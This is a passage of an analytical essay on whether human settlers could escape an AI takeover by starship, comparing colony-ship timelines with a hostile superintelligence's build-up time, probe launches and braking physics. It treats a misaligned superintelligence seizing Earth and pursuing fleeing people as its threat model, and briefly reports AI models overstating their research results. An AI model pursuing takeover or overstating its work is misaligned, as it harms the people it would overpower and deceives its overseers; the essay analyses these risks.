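Even the earliest of these dates is optimistic for settlers. Voyager 1 weighs 723 kilograms, and speed records are weak evidence of when anyone could move thousands of tonnes.

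Millis (2011), in *Energy, Incessant Obsolescence, and the First Interstellar Missions*, starts from energy instead, which allows the calculation to include the ship's mass. World energy production grew by an average of 1.89% a year between 1980 and 2007. In 1985, Space Shuttle launches used 1.3 millionths of the energy the United States consumed, their highest share in any year. Millis assumes that the whole world will one day devote the same share of its energy to a starship, and asks when one year's share will be enough.

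A minimal colony ship with 500 people and a mass of 25,000 tonnes could launch in 2196 at the earliest, if all the energy goes into the ship's motion. Changing the growth rate by one standard deviation moves that date to 2106 or 4220. A ten-tonne probe that flies to Alpha Centauri at 0.06c and stops there would have to wait until about 2463. Millis points out that Freeman Dyson in 1968, working from money, and Brice Cassenti in 1982, working from speed, also concluded that interstellar flight was two centuries away, so the estimated wait has not shortened in more than forty years.

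The colony ship can launch before the probe only because it is so slow. It leaves at 42 km/s, just enough to escape the Sun from Earth's orbit, and has no destination. Millis argues that travel time is irrelevant to a ship whose purpose is survival. That is reasonable if the danger stays on Earth, but badly wrong if something pursues the ship. Even if the Sun's gravity did not slow it, the ship would be only 0.04 light-years away after 300 years, and a probe launched then at 0.5c would catch it within about a month.

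Millis's method gives much later dates for faster ships. The table again assumes perfect efficiency, and every ship in it except the first has to brake as well as accelerate.

| Ship | Speed | Energy needed, compared with world production in 2007 | Departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millis's colony ship | 42 km/s | 24 minutes' worth | about 2200 |
| The same ship | 0.01c | 5 months' worth | about 2690 |
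| The same ship | 0.1c | 45 years' worth | about 2930 |
| Chrysalis | 0.01c | 43,000 years' worth | about 3300 |

The weakest assumption is that only a millionth of the world's energy would go to escape, since a frightened world would devote more. A larger share could supply enough energy to launch the first ship today. The 0.1c ship needs 45 times the world's energy output in 2007, so settlers could not launch it soon without a far larger industry, whatever share of the energy they received.

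All of these trends describe what people achieved without machines that could do their engineering for them. In Millis's model, world energy production has to double 25 times, at 37 years per doubling, before the 0.1c ship can leave. If automated factories that build more factories doubled production every year, the same growth would take 25 years. In Heller's trend, getting from Voyager 1's speed to 0.2c takes fewer than 12 doublings, and no law of physics requires each to take 15 years. A superintelligence would not have to wait until 2191 or 2930 for its ships, so people can't rely on these dates for protection against it.

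### When a takeover might come

Leading AI developers expect human-level systems soon. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years, according to the Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). Shane Legg, another co-founder, gives "Minimal AGI" a 65% chance of arriving before 2028, Digg reported in November.

METR, an independent evaluator, tracks the length of task that AI models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. It reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that this length doubles about every 3.6 months on largely software tasks, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours. If that pace held, they would reach 2,000 hours, or one working year, in autumn 2028.

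In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic, even though they have an interest in sounding confident. AI experts had expected too little progress, and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and the public had underestimated it the most. So Hassabis's and Legg's dates may be somewhat early, but these results give little reason to push them back by decades.

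Sceptics have good arguments too. Most of METR's tasks have answers that a program can check, unlike the work of running a civilisation. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, describes a test in which two models were asked to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. It reports that one achieved 15% of the human method's gain and the other 2%, and that both overstated their results. Several steps also separate AGI from a takeover, and Todd's scoring covers none of them. A system with human abilities would first have to lead to a superintelligence, which would then have to be misaligned and defeat whatever controls people had put in place.

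On Heller's trend, the most favourable to the settlers, a ship leaves in 2191. If the takeover happens in 2035, an illustrative early date, G is −156. A commenter under the Centauri Dreams article on Chrysalis dismisses the industry's "real soon now" and puts AGI "probably within a century". A takeover at the end of that century, in 2126, would still leave G at −65. For G to be positive on this trend, people must still be in charge of Earth 165 years from now.

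### Garrett's argument

The astronomer Michael Garrett reached a similar conclusion in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare in the universe?* (2024), which tries to explain why astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations. A "great filter" is a barrier that almost no civilisation gets past. Garrett assumes that AI, and later superintelligence, arises early in any civilisation's technical development. The means of reducing the danger it poses, particularly the ability to live on several planets, develop more slowly, so the danger arrives while everyone still lives on one world. Most civilisations would then broadcast only briefly, and searches would probably miss them.

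This is not a very convincing explanation of the silence. Life may be rare, as Garrett acknowledges in listing other possible filters. A superintelligence that outlived its makers might also spread where they had not. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* objects that it is hard to explain why a civilisation with AI-run industry would not send out at least some quiet probes.

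Garrett's comparison of the two rates does not depend on aliens, however, because people can observe both on Earth. Garrett considers civilisations that fail to settle even the planets of their own star in time. His comparison applies more strongly to a refuge at another star, which is far harder to reach.

*Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) concludes from Garrett that people have little time and should develop space technology quickly. It recommends self-replicating machines because their numbers grow exponentially. But it also says that these machines need AI to work effectively, so people would have to develop more of the technology they want to escape.

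### Ships that AI helps to build

Suppose that at today's pace a colony ship is s years away and the takeover is a years away. Then G = a − s. If AI makes both kinds of work go k times faster,

G = (a − s) / k

If starships are 165 years away (s) and an AI takeover is nine years away (a), the settlers' head start (G) is −156 years. Speeding up both timelines tenfold changes G to about −16 years, but no shared speed-up (k) makes it positive. The settlers can get a head start only if AI speeds up shipbuilding more than it speeds up its own development. If the takeover date stayed fixed, AI would have to do 165 years of starship work in nine, about 18 times faster.

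Starships seem unlikely to come before superintelligence by default. AI research is largely software work, and models can already do a good deal of it. A starship needs fusion experiments, mines and shipyards, which take time however clever the designer is. People could try to reverse the order by using AI for engineering while banning work on more capable AI. They would then need to maintain the ban while the ship was being built and for the whole of the head start after it left.

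AI could also make the ship smaller. Another suggestion in the comments on Chrysalis is a seed ship, on which machines raise the first generation of settlers shortly before or after arrival. A seed ship of, say, 100 tonnes would need about two months of 2007's world energy production to reach 0.1c and brake, compared with 45 years for a ship carrying 500 people. This is far less energy than any other way of sending a colony would need. But the commenter's version relies on robots with AGI, so it could not leave until people had built the technology that starts the race. The settlers would also take AGI with them, and their children would depend on it being well aligned.

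### Three calendars

A ship needs a head start of 38 years at 0.1c, or 421 years at 0.01c, to reach Proxima before a 0.99c pursuer. G and the superintelligence's build-up time (B) must together add up to at least that head start.

**G is negative** when the settlers leave after the takeover. If the takeover comes in 2035 and they leave in 2191 at 0.2c, they need a head start of 17 years, so B, the delay between the takeover and the first fast probes, must be at least 173 years. The superintelligence must also let people live, build a starship and leave. People would have little reason to flee a superintelligence that did all this. In a more plausible case, a finished ship at the edge of the solar system leaves five years after the takeover. At 0.1c, it needs B to be at least 43 years. It must also be built by 2035, and no fusion rocket has flown yet.

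**G is 50 years.** A ship at 0.1c now reaches Proxima about 12 years before the pursuer, even if B is zero. Chrysalis, at 0.01c, would be only half a light-year from Earth at the takeover and would need a B of another 371 years to arrive first. A 50-year gap requires either an early ship or a late takeover. If the takeover comes in 2100, the settlers have to leave in 2050, which by Long's estimate is before even the first gram-scale sail. If the ship leaves in 2191, people have to keep control until 2241, either because superintelligence turns out to be far harder than it looks or because governments forbid it and enforce the ban for two centuries. With a ban, the colony would be insurance against its eventual failure. This is the most coherent case for a refuge, but it depends much more on politics than on spacecraft technology.

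If G is 300 years, a generation ship on Project Hyperion's 250-year schedule would found its colony 54 years before a 0.99c pursuer arrived, again assuming B is zero. Chrysalis would still lose unless B reached 121 years. For a takeover in 2035, the ship would have to have left in 1735, almost seventy years before the first steam locomotive. If the ship leaves in 2191, people would have to hold off a takeover until 2491. In that case settlers would do better not to board Chrysalis, because ships built later in those three centuries would probably pass it.

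## How soon a superintelligence could launch

After taking over Earth, a superintelligence would still need some build-up time (B) to design its probes, build the industry to power them and construct a launcher.

Few people have tried to calculate B. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who expects superhuman AI agents to develop near-light-speed spacecraft "a year or two" after they take over research. Epoch AI replies that the date depends on how capable the AIs are and how hard the spacecraft are to develop, and that almost nobody has studied the difficulty. One of the few detailed models is more than a decade old.

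### Solar collectors made from Mercury

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, asked whether a civilisation could send self-replicating probes to every galaxy within its reach. They use exploratory engineering, which works out what known physics allows without predicting when anyone will do it. They assume that people can eventually copy anything that happens in nature and automate any task humans can perform. On that basis, they treat AI and self-replicating machines as plausible "over the next few millennia". They argue that a fast launch is feasible, but their timetable starts once those machines exist, so it leaves out the time needed to invent them.

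Armstrong and Sandberg's boldest guess is the mass of the replicator. They take their upper limit, 500 tonnes, from a 1980 design by Robert Freitas that used conservative technology and needed 500 years to copy itself, largely because it gathered fuel slowly. But an acorn, which is in effect a solar-powered machine that builds a factory for more acorns, can weigh one gram. A few grams of memory that stored data as densely as DNA would hold the replicator's AI and blueprints. They settle on 30 grams for the whole replicator, including its manipulator arms.

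A Dyson swarm, a huge number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun, powers the launches. Machines mine Mercury for material, and each new collector beams energy back to speed up the mining. The process begins with one square kilometre of solar panels. Collectors turn a third of the sunlight into useful power, and a tenth of that power goes into throwing material off the planet. Half the material is suitable for collectors, which take five years to make and place in orbit. On these assumptions, the machines take Mercury apart in 31 years and 85 days, and most of the mass leaves in the last four years.

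Fixed launchers, such as long electromagnetic guns, then accelerate the probes with 50% efficiency, so they carry fuel only for stopping. The finished swarm could send two 15-tonne fusion probes at 0.8c to each of 760 million galaxies in six hours, but with 500-tonne replicators this would take 11,400 years.

### What sets the 31 years

A simpler calculation shows which assumptions matter. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, a square metre receives about 9,000 watts, of which 3,000 become useful power and 300 go into lifting material. Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes about nine megajoules, so a square metre of collector lifts roughly a tonne a year. Half of that becomes new collectors, at 3.9 kilograms per square metre, which is enough for another 135 square metres. If A is the area of working collectors and τ is the processing time in years, then:

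new area per year at time t = 135 × A(t − τ)

The finished swarm covers 4.2 × 10^16 square kilometres. This version of the calculation ignores that lifting material gets easier as the planet shrinks, and it gives 36 years instead of 31, which is close enough for comparing assumptions.

| Change to the assumptions | Years to dismantle Mercury |
|---|---|
| None | 36 |
| Start with 1,000 km² of panels | 29 |
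| One-tenth as much power for lifting | 59 |
| Processing takes 10 years | 63 |
| Processing takes 1 year | 10 |
| Processing takes 1 month | 1.7 |

Starting a thousand times larger saves only seven years, because exponential growth soon makes up the difference. The processing time matters most, and Armstrong and Sandberg chose five years for it as a cautious round figure.

The swarm's area doubles about every eight months on average, even though each cycle takes five years. Sunlight near Mercury is so strong that a collector can supply the energy for several hundred successors before the first of them leaves the factory. Growing from one square kilometre to the full swarm requires about 55 doublings, which would take 275 years if each took five years.

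The model is weaker on machinery because it counts the energy used in mining and refining but not the work of building more mines, refineries and electromagnetic guns, which would also have to double every eight months.

### How fast automated industry could double

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) estimates how fast machinery could reproduce itself on Earth. The calculation uses American input–output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Today, the supply of workers limits how many factories are worth building. If robots did all the work and the economy reinvested everything it made, output would double about once a year with 2017 production methods. Construction delays would lengthen the doubling time, but it would stay well under two years.

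Binder's longer series tests this figure. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* suspects that the long lead times of chip factories would limit growth in the rest of the economy. Binder replies that chips are only a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, but admits not having studied the bottleneck in detail. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* leaves out offices and other things that only human workers need, and allows cheaper, shorter-lived machines and older production methods. These changes reduce the doubling time to between four and eight months, so the Mercury model's eight months is not wildly optimistic. The essay also finds that once construction delays are as long as the doubling time, shortening them raises growth far more than making the machines more productive. Processing time is so important on Mercury for the same reason.

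Better technology might allow much faster growth. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* designs a solar power system from thin, short-lived panels and finds that it could double in ten days to a month, even if every link in the supply chain added twelve days of delay. The essay notes that robots and chips have longer supply chains and could slow the economy as a whole. Still, materials in its design spend an average of two or three days in processing, while Armstrong and Sandberg allow five years for processing and placement in orbit.

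All these rates assume that an automated economy is already in place, but hardly any of it exists today. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that about 16,000 humanoid robots were produced worldwide in 2025. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China at best, and two years or more in most Western countries. The paper's figures assume that people run the expansion. Binder expects the economy to take several years to double its output for the first time, and electricity generation to double in about four years and again in another two.

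A superintelligence that got rid of its human workers too early would have to start with whatever robots it had. It would have good reason to wait until people had built more. If it did, much of the slow first phase would be over before the takeover.

Research also takes time, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes the best case that it would not take long. The essay argues that once AI matches human researchers, a century of technological progress within a decade is more likely than not, and its conservative scenario gives more than three centuries in that time. On the historical trend in vehicle speeds, starships are about 165 years away. That would shrink to 16 or 17 years at a century of progress per decade, and to five or six at three centuries per decade. Physical experiments could slow this down, though the essay allows for that by requiring ten times as much research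 effort. Construction can also start before the research ends, since solar collectors and robots are useful before the probe design is finished.

### The energy for a few probes

A superintelligence does not need a finished Dyson swarm to reach one colony. The table below uses Armstrong and Sandberg's three probe designs, each with a 30-gram replicator. The last column gives the area of solar collectors near Mercury needed to power one launch a year, given that the launcher loses half the energy.

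| Speed | Rocket for stopping | Launch mass | Energy of motion | World energy production in 2007 | Collectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | Fission | 35 tonnes | 4.9 × 10^20 J | 1 year's worth | 10,000 km² |
| 0.8c | Fusion | 15 tonnes | 9.0 × 10^20 J | 1.8 years' worth | 19,000 km² |
| 0.99c | Antimatter | 5 kg | 2.7 × 10^18 J | 2 days' worth | 60 km² |

The fastest probe takes the least energy to launch because it weighs so little. But it relies on antimatter, the most speculative of the three fuels, and the table leaves out the energy needed to make the antimatter.

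Sending a probe to every nearby star at once would still take little of the Sun's energy. Sandberg uses a density of 0.004 planetary systems per cubic light-year, which gives about 17,000 within 100 light-years. At 9.0 × 10^20 joules per fusion probe, sending one to each would take about 1.5 × 10^25 joules, which the Sun gives off in 0.04 seconds. After accounting for losses in the collectors and launcher, the launches would take a quarter of a second of the Sun's output, or half a second with a spare for each star in case dust destroys one. A swarm less than a hundred-millionth complete could send the 17,000 probes within a year.

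Starting from one square kilometre, the collector area has to double about 14 times to launch one fusion probe a year, and 55 times to complete the whole swarm. The next table assumes that the doubling times found for industry on Earth would also hold on Mercury.

| Doubling time | One probe a year | Complete swarm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 28 years | 110 years |
| 1 year | 14 years | 55 years |
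| 4 to 8 months | 5 to 9 years | 18 to 37 years |
| 10 days to 1 month | 5 to 14 months | 1.5 to 4.5 years |

The superintelligence might not need Mercury. One fusion probe a year takes about 57 terawatts, roughly 16 times the world's present electricity generation, so generation would have to double four times. If the whole world followed Binder's schedule for the United States and then doubled its generation every year, it would reach that level in about eight years.

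A heavier replicator would delay the launch. Every tenfold increase in its mass requires a little over three more doublings, or about two years at eight months each. With a 500-tonne replicator, a fusion probe would weigh 250 million tonnes at launch, and its kinetic energy would equal 30 million years of world energy production at the 2007 rate. In the simplified Mercury model, the collectors would need about 29 years to reach the power for one such launch a year, compared with 11 years for the 30-gram replicator. B would therefore be longer if small replicators are impossible.

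Building the launcher could also cause delay, because the 31 years include no time for it. The barrel of an electromagnetic gun has to be (gamma − 1) × c² / a long, where gamma is the Lorentz factor at launch speed and a is the acceleration. Even at a million times Earth's gravity, a gun that fires probes at 0.8c would be 6 million kilometres long, about 16 times the distance to the Moon. It would also have to deliver a year's worth of stored energy in less than a minute. In *Anders Sandberg on Space Colonization*, an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Sandberg calls such guns feasible but cumbersome and considers lasers more promising. A laser needs no barrel, but its beam spreads with distance, so Sandberg suggests refocusing it with a long line of free-floating lenses.

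Sandberg also says in the interview that it hardly matters whether the launches to other galaxies take six hours or, with less efficient rockets, 15 years. That is true of journeys lasting millions of years, but if a less efficient design delayed the first launch by 15 years, a colony at Proxima would have 15 more years to prepare.

### Direct flights or star by star

People often picture probes spreading from star to star, pausing at each to build the next generation. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) traces this picture to the astrophysicist Michael Hart, who argued in 1975 that travellers at 0.1c could fill the galaxy within 2 million years, pauses included. The pauses matter little on that timescale, but they would make a great difference to a pursuit. If the stops are d light-years apart, the front advances at:

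front speed = d / (d/v2 + rebuild time)

If the stops are five light-years apart and each new system needs 40 years before it can launch its own probes, a front of probes cruising at 0.99c advances at an average of only 0.11c. Cruising at 0.5c reduces that average only slightly, to 0.10c. A colony ship travelling at 0.1c with a 50-year head start would be about 50 light-years from Earth when the 0.99c front caught it, compared with 5.6 light-years for a probe pursuing it directly at 0.99c.

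Sandberg estimates that putting a new system's resources to use takes 40 years. A replicator that builds only enough industry for its next launch may need much less time. If rebuilding took one year, the expansion front would advance at 0.83c.

A superintelligence could avoid most of these delays by launching probes from the Sun to every target at once, as Armstrong and Sandberg propose. At 0.99c, a direct flight over 100 light-years takes 101 years, while covering the same distance in 20 hops with 40-year stops takes about 860. Since the Sun can power probes to all 17,000 nearby systems, settlers cannot count on a superintelligence spreading by hops. Its slower spread would protect them only if long-range launches proved unreliable, or if it was searching for raw materials and saw no reason to hurry.

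### Gathering resources before launching

In Sandberg's 200-light-year race, a poorer group that first gathers resources at nearby stars still beats a rival that leaves at once, finishing in 214 years to the rival's 240. The poorer group owns a fifth of the solar system's resources and sends its first probes to neighbouring stars at 0.55c. The volume of space it controls grows with the cube of time, so the energy available for each later probe soon rises steeply. But probe speed levels off near c, while each further year of gathering still delays the launch by a year. By Sandberg's formula, the best time to stop gathering is after about 12 years, when the group can launch at about 0.99c. If it gathered for less than seven years, it would lose the race.

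The example assumes that the group can use new resources as soon as it reaches them, and Sandberg notes that a delay could defeat the strategy. With a 40-year delay, the total becomes 12 + 40 + 202 = 254 years, and the group that left at once arrives first. The strategy works better over longer distances, where even a small gain in speed saves many years.

A superintelligence would have little need to visit other stars before pursuing settlers, because it could get far more energy than it needs from the Sun. It could still spend extra years at home building a faster probe. Raising the probe's speed from 0.5c to 0.8c would shorten the trip to Proxima by 3.2 years and a 100-light-year trip by 75 years. Raising it further to 0.99c would save one more year to Proxima and 24 more over 100 light-years. The superintelligence would therefore reach a nearby colony soonest by sending the first probe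 that works. For a distant colony, waiting a decade or two for a faster probe might be worthwhile, and the superintelligence could also launch slow probes early and faster ones later.

### Plausible values of B

A colony ship travelling at 0.1c needs a 37-year head start to reach Proxima before a pursuer travelling at 0.8c. The takeover gap (G) it needs is 37 years minus B.

| Circumstances at the takeover | B | G needed |
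|---|---|---|
| Automated industry and a powerful launcher already exist | Under 1 year | 37 years |
| Little automated industry, but it can double within weeks | 2 years | 35 years |
| Industry doubles every 4 to 12 months, with light replicators | 10 years | 27 years |
| The same, but the replicator weighs 500 tonnes | 30 years | 7 years |

Ten years is a reasonable middle value for an early takeover, since most estimates based on known production methods fall between five and fourteen years. Two years would require new technology in almost every industry at once. More than 30 years is possible if self-replication or launching at such speeds is much harder than Armstrong and Sandberg think, and no one has yet done the engineering that would rule this out.

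The build-up time B is also likely to be shorter when the gap G is longer. A takeover decades after the colony ship leaves would probably find far more automated industry than exists now. The ship itself is evidence of that, because only a civilisation rich in energy could launch one. The energy needed to get 500 people to 0.1c and stop them would bring 25 fusion probes to 0.8c. If a laser or some other fixed launcher had propelled the settlers' ship, it would still be there for the superintelligence to use. Settlers who get a 50-year gap because the takeover comes late therefore shouldn't expect another ten or thirty years of build-up time.

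## How braking limits speed

A pursuer can use a gun or laser near the Sun to accelerate a probe to 0.8c or 0.99c, but the launcher can only push outwards, so it can't slow the probe at its destination. The first probe to reach a star will also have no second launcher there to stop it. At 0.8c, it would cross a planetary system the size of ours in about ten hours and continue into empty space. A replicator has to land on an asteroid or planet before it can build anything, so the probe must carry its own brakes.

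Bailer-Jones concludes that laser sails can only fly past their target. The physicist Robert Forward's 1984 proposal for a laser-pushed sail that could make a round trip may be an exception. Near the destination, the sail splits in two. The outer ring flies ahead and reflects the laser beam from home onto the front of the inner sail, slowing it down. The laser has to stay focused on the ring across several light-years during braking. A superintelligence with much of the Sun's power might manage this. Settlers would be unwise to try it, because a superintelligence that took over during their flight would control the laser they need to slow down.

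### Stopping with a rocket

The probes that Armstrong and Sandberg designed stop by throwing mass forwards, and the faster the exhaust, the less mass they need. The relativistic rocket equation is:

Δv = c × tanh((w/c) × ln(m0/m1))

Here Δv is the change in speed, w is the effective exhaust speed, and m0 and m1 are the rocket's masses before and after the burn. Their quotient, m0/m1, is the mass ratio. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, never reaches 1, so no rocket can reach c. With v and w as fractions of c, the mass ratio needed to stop from speed v is:

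mass ratio = ((1 + v) / (1 − v))^(1/(2w))

The next table gives the mass a probe needs when it starts braking so that 30 grams of replicator remain at the end.

| Engine | Exhaust speed | From 0.5c | From 0.8c | From 0.99c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 0.0397c | 31.1 tonnes | 32 million tonnes | 2.9 × 10^24 tonnes |
| Fusion | 0.0843c | 20.2 kg | 13.6 tonnes | 1.28 billion tonnes |
| Antimatter | 0.567c | 79 g | 208 g | 3.2 kg |

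For the fusion probe at 0.8c, the bracket is 1.8/0.2 = 9 and the exponent is 1/(2 × 0.0843) = 5.93. Raising 9 to that power gives about 456,000, and multiplying by 30 grams gives 13.7 tonnes, which matches the table apart from rounding.

The bracket is 3 at 0.5c and 9 at 0.8c, so this increase in speed squares the mass ratio for any engine. The antimatter probe's ratio rises only from 2.6 to 6.9, but the fission probe's rises from a million to a trillion, which is far too high to be practical. At 0.99c, where the bracket is 199, the fission probe and its fuel would have one and a half times the mass of Jupiter.

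Each engine therefore has a practical top speed, which depends on the largest mass ratio its builder will accept. Most real rockets have ratios below 20, according to Bailer-Jones. The table below gives the highest speed from which each engine can stop, including one with the 0.033c exhaust planned for Daedalus.

| Mass ratio | Fission | Daedalus | Ideal fusion | Antimatter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
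| 20 | 0.12c | 0.10c | 0.25c | 0.94c |
| 100 | 0.18c | 0.15c | 0.37c | 0.99c |
| 1,000 | 0.27c | 0.22c | 0.52c | 0.999c |
| 1 million | 0.50c | 0.43c | 0.82c | over 0.9999c |

The rocket equation limits even a perfect rocket, which turns all its fuel into light and sends it out in a single direction. Sandberg calculates that to stop from a Lorentz factor of 2 (0.87c), such a rocket must begin braking at 3.7 times the mass of its payload, and from a Lorentz factor of 10, at 19.9 times. At 0.99c the minimum ratio is 14, compared with 107 for the antimatter engine in the table.

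### How good the engines would have to be

Armstrong and Sandberg assume a fusion engine that burns all its fuel and puts all the energy into the exhaust. They allow only 5% of the rocket's mass for structure, which the rocket also consumes during the burn. Their chosen fuel, deuterium and tritium, releases most of its energy in neutrons, which a magnetic nozzle cannot steer. Deuterium and helium-3 would avoid this and yield about as much energy. But in the Daedalus design, which used that fuel, each three-gram pellet would have released only about a sixth of the energy of complete fusion.

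At the lower exhaust speed of 0.033c, the fusion probe needs 8.6 billion tonnes to stop from 0.8c, instead of 13.6 tonnes. To stop from 0.5c, it needs about 500 tonnes. *The optimisation of low-acceleration interstellar relativistic rocket trajectories using genetic algorithms* (2017) also assumes 0.033c for fusion, so the lower figure is not unduly pessimistic. If 0.033c is the best that fusion can do, and builders will accept a mass ratio of at most a million, fusion probes have to stay below about 0.43c. They would reach Proxima nearly five years later than probes at 0.8c, and a colony 100 light-years away nearly 110 years later.

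Antimatter rockets could brake from higher speeds. Hydrogen and antihydrogen annihilate into short-lived particles called pions, about three-fifths of which are electrically charged. Magnetic fields can steer the charged pions into a jet, but the neutral ones decay almost at once into gamma rays, which escape. Westmoreland (2009), in *A note on relativistic rocketry*, calculated that a perfectly aimed jet would carry 40% of the energy and have an effective speed of 0.58c. Armstrong and Sandberg call this a middle-of-the-road estimate because the same paper suggested catching the gamma rays in a shield, whose glow would provide more thrust.

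Westmoreland later withdrew that suggestion after a reviewer pointed out serious problems. The shield would be far too heavy for the thrust it gave. By the formula in the correction, a tungsten shield one centimetre thick, glowing at its melting point, could slow a craft by at most 0.0002 metres per second squared. Stopping from 0.99c would take more than 300,000 years. An exhaust speed of 0.58c is therefore close to the ceiling for this kind of engine, but a much slower exhaust would still be enough. At only 0.3c, a 200-kilogram probe could bring a 30-gram replicator to a stop from 0.99c.

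Making the fuel is the harder problem. Armstrong and Sandberg allow 4.5 × 10^17 joules for the fuel of each five-kilogram probe, assuming that the factory turns energy into mass without loss. If less than about one joule in 2,000 ended up in the fuel, the antimatter probe would require more energy than a 15-tonne fusion probe.

All three designs also need an engine that shrinks as it runs, because only the replicator is left at the end of the burn. This is a serious problem for fission because a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of fuel, tens of kilograms for a bare sphere of uranium-235 and less with good reflectors. If the engine stopped when the probe was down to 10 kilograms, the probe would still be moving at 0.23c. Letting the final stage weigh 10 kilograms would solve this, but it would raise the launch mass to about 10,000 tonnes, some 300 times that of the original design. The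 industry behind the launch would then have to double about eight more times.

Fusion has no critical mass, but the engine would have to produce a great deal of power for its weight. Even if the 15-tonne probe spread its burn over ten years, it would release an average of 15 gigawatts, as much as fifteen large nuclear reactors, with an engine and structure that together weigh at most 750 kilograms. No known physical law rules this out, and a superintelligence might well design something better. But the masses in Armstrong and Sandberg's table are based on the energy in the fuel, and nobody has designed the engines.

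### Braking against interstellar gas

A craft can also slow down without propellant by using drag from the thin gas between the stars. *Propellantless space exploration* (2025) describes magnetic and electric sails that do this, as well as light sails that turn to brake against the target star's light. It calls such methods speculative for interstellar missions. Armstrong and Sandberg leave magnetic sails out of their designs to keep their assumptions conservative.

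A magnetic sail is a loop of superconducting cable. Zubrin and Martin (2000), in *The Magnetic Sail*, a study for NASA, imagine a loop tens of kilometres across that unwinds from a drum. Once someone has started the current, it flows indefinitely without further power. Its magnetic field deflects the charged particles that the craft runs into, and the particles push back. If the gas behaves as a fluid, the drag is:

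drag = 1.175π × (ρ × √μ × I × R² × V²)^(2/3)

Here ρ is the density of the ionised gas, μ is the magnetic constant, I is the current, R is the loop's radius and V is the craft's speed. Neutral atoms pass through the field unaffected. Drag is proportional to V^(4/3), so it weakens as the craft slows. A craft braking from 0.05c to 35 km/s would lose half its speed in the first 4% of the braking time and spend most of the remaining time losing the last few hundred kilometres per second.

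The electric sail works better at low speeds. It consists of long wires with a strong positive charge, which repel the protons in interstellar gas. An electron gun has to keep removing the electrons that the wires attract. The force collapses above a certain speed because the protons have too much energy for the wires to deflect. At 0.1c a proton carries 4.7 million electronvolts, so the wires need millions of volts or more.

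In *Combining Magnetic and Electric Sails for Interstellar Deceleration* (2016), Perakis and Hein simulated a probe that brakes with each type of sail in turn. They use the same drag law with a constant 3.4 times smaller, taken from work by Freeland, who later published the full calculations in *Mathematics of Magsails* (2015). Their probe weighs 750 kilograms, about as much as Voyager 1, and carries up to 7.5 tonnes of braking equipment. It takes 28.8 years to slow from 0.05c to 35 km/s. An electric sail alone takes 34.9 years. A magnetic sail alone takes 39.7 years with a loop 1,000 kilometres in radius, which Perakis and Hein consider unrealistic, and nearly 300 years if the radius is limited to 50 kilometres.

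Faster craft need more distance to stop. A four-tonne craft arriving at 0.1c would need about 2.5 light-years, more than half the distance to Alpha Centauri. At 0.08c, increasing the mass of the braking equipment from four to ten times that of the craft shortens the braking time only from 55.9 years to 53.8.

Gros (2017), in *Universal scaling relation for magnetic sails*, followed individual protons through the field instead of treating the gas as a fluid. The loop then acts like a solid disc of this area:

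effective area = 0.081 × πR² × [ln(I / (β × 1.55 million amperes))]³

β is the speed as a fraction of c. At 0.1c the area falls to zero when the current drops to 155,000 amperes, because the protons then go straight through. The best current for the weight of the cable is 420,000 amperes. At that current, the loop has to sweep through a column of ionised gas weighing about three times as much as the craft before it stops.

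Gros calculates that a craft flying to Proxima at 0.1c would need a loop 1,600 kilometres in radius and a total mass of 1,500 tonnes, about half of it cable. It would brake over 0.37 light-years, and the whole trip would take 58 years. A mission to the star Trappist-1 at a three-hundredth of light speed needs only 1.5 tonnes but takes 12,000 years.

The two models differ sharply on whether some sails work at all. Gros notes that an earlier design by Zubrin and a colleague, which carries 159,000 amperes at 0.1c, is almost exactly at the point where the sail stops reflecting protons. Zubrin and Martin think the fluid model is probably closer to reality but expect the truth to lie between the two. Nobody has tested either model in interstellar gas.

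None of these results covers a pursuer at 0.5c or more, because Gros's equations of motion hold only well below c. If the current has to grow with the proton's relativistic momentum, the best current rises to 2.4 million amperes at 0.5c, 5.6 million at 0.8c and 29 million at 0.99c, and the cable gets heavier in proportion. Small probes need very long stopping distances even at 0.1c. By Gros's formulas, a craft with a hundredth of the mass needs a hundred times the distance, so a 15-tonne craft would need 37 light-years to stop. A superintelligence could use much better superconductors, but on present evidence a fast, light pursuer has to brake with a rocket.

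### Stopping a ship full of people

A crewed ship needs the same mass ratio as a 30-gram replicator, but its payload is much heavier. The 25,000-tonne colony ship in Millis's estimates weighs as much as 830 million replicators. Even with the ideal fusion engine, it would have to weigh 17 million tonnes when it starts to brake from 0.5c. An antimatter ship braking from 0.99c would have to start at 2.7 million tonnes, almost half of it antimatter.

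Braking from 0.1c is easier than from higher speeds but still takes an enormous amount of fuel. At Daedalus's exhaust velocity the mass ratio is 21, so the ship weighs about 520,000 tonnes when it begins braking. If it also has to accelerate by rocket, the ratio is squared, as Bailer-Jones explains, because the first burn must also accelerate the braking fuel. The ship would then weigh 11 million tonnes at departure. A launcher at home would save 95% of that mass, but settlers would have to build one large enough for a ship while people still controlled Earth.

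People also limit how hard the ship can brake, but this matters less than it seems. At a steady deceleration a, stopping takes gamma × v/a years and covers (gamma − 1) × c²/a light-years. At 1 g the results are:

| Speed | Years to stop | Distance (light-years) | Years lost compared with unbraked flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| 0.5c | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
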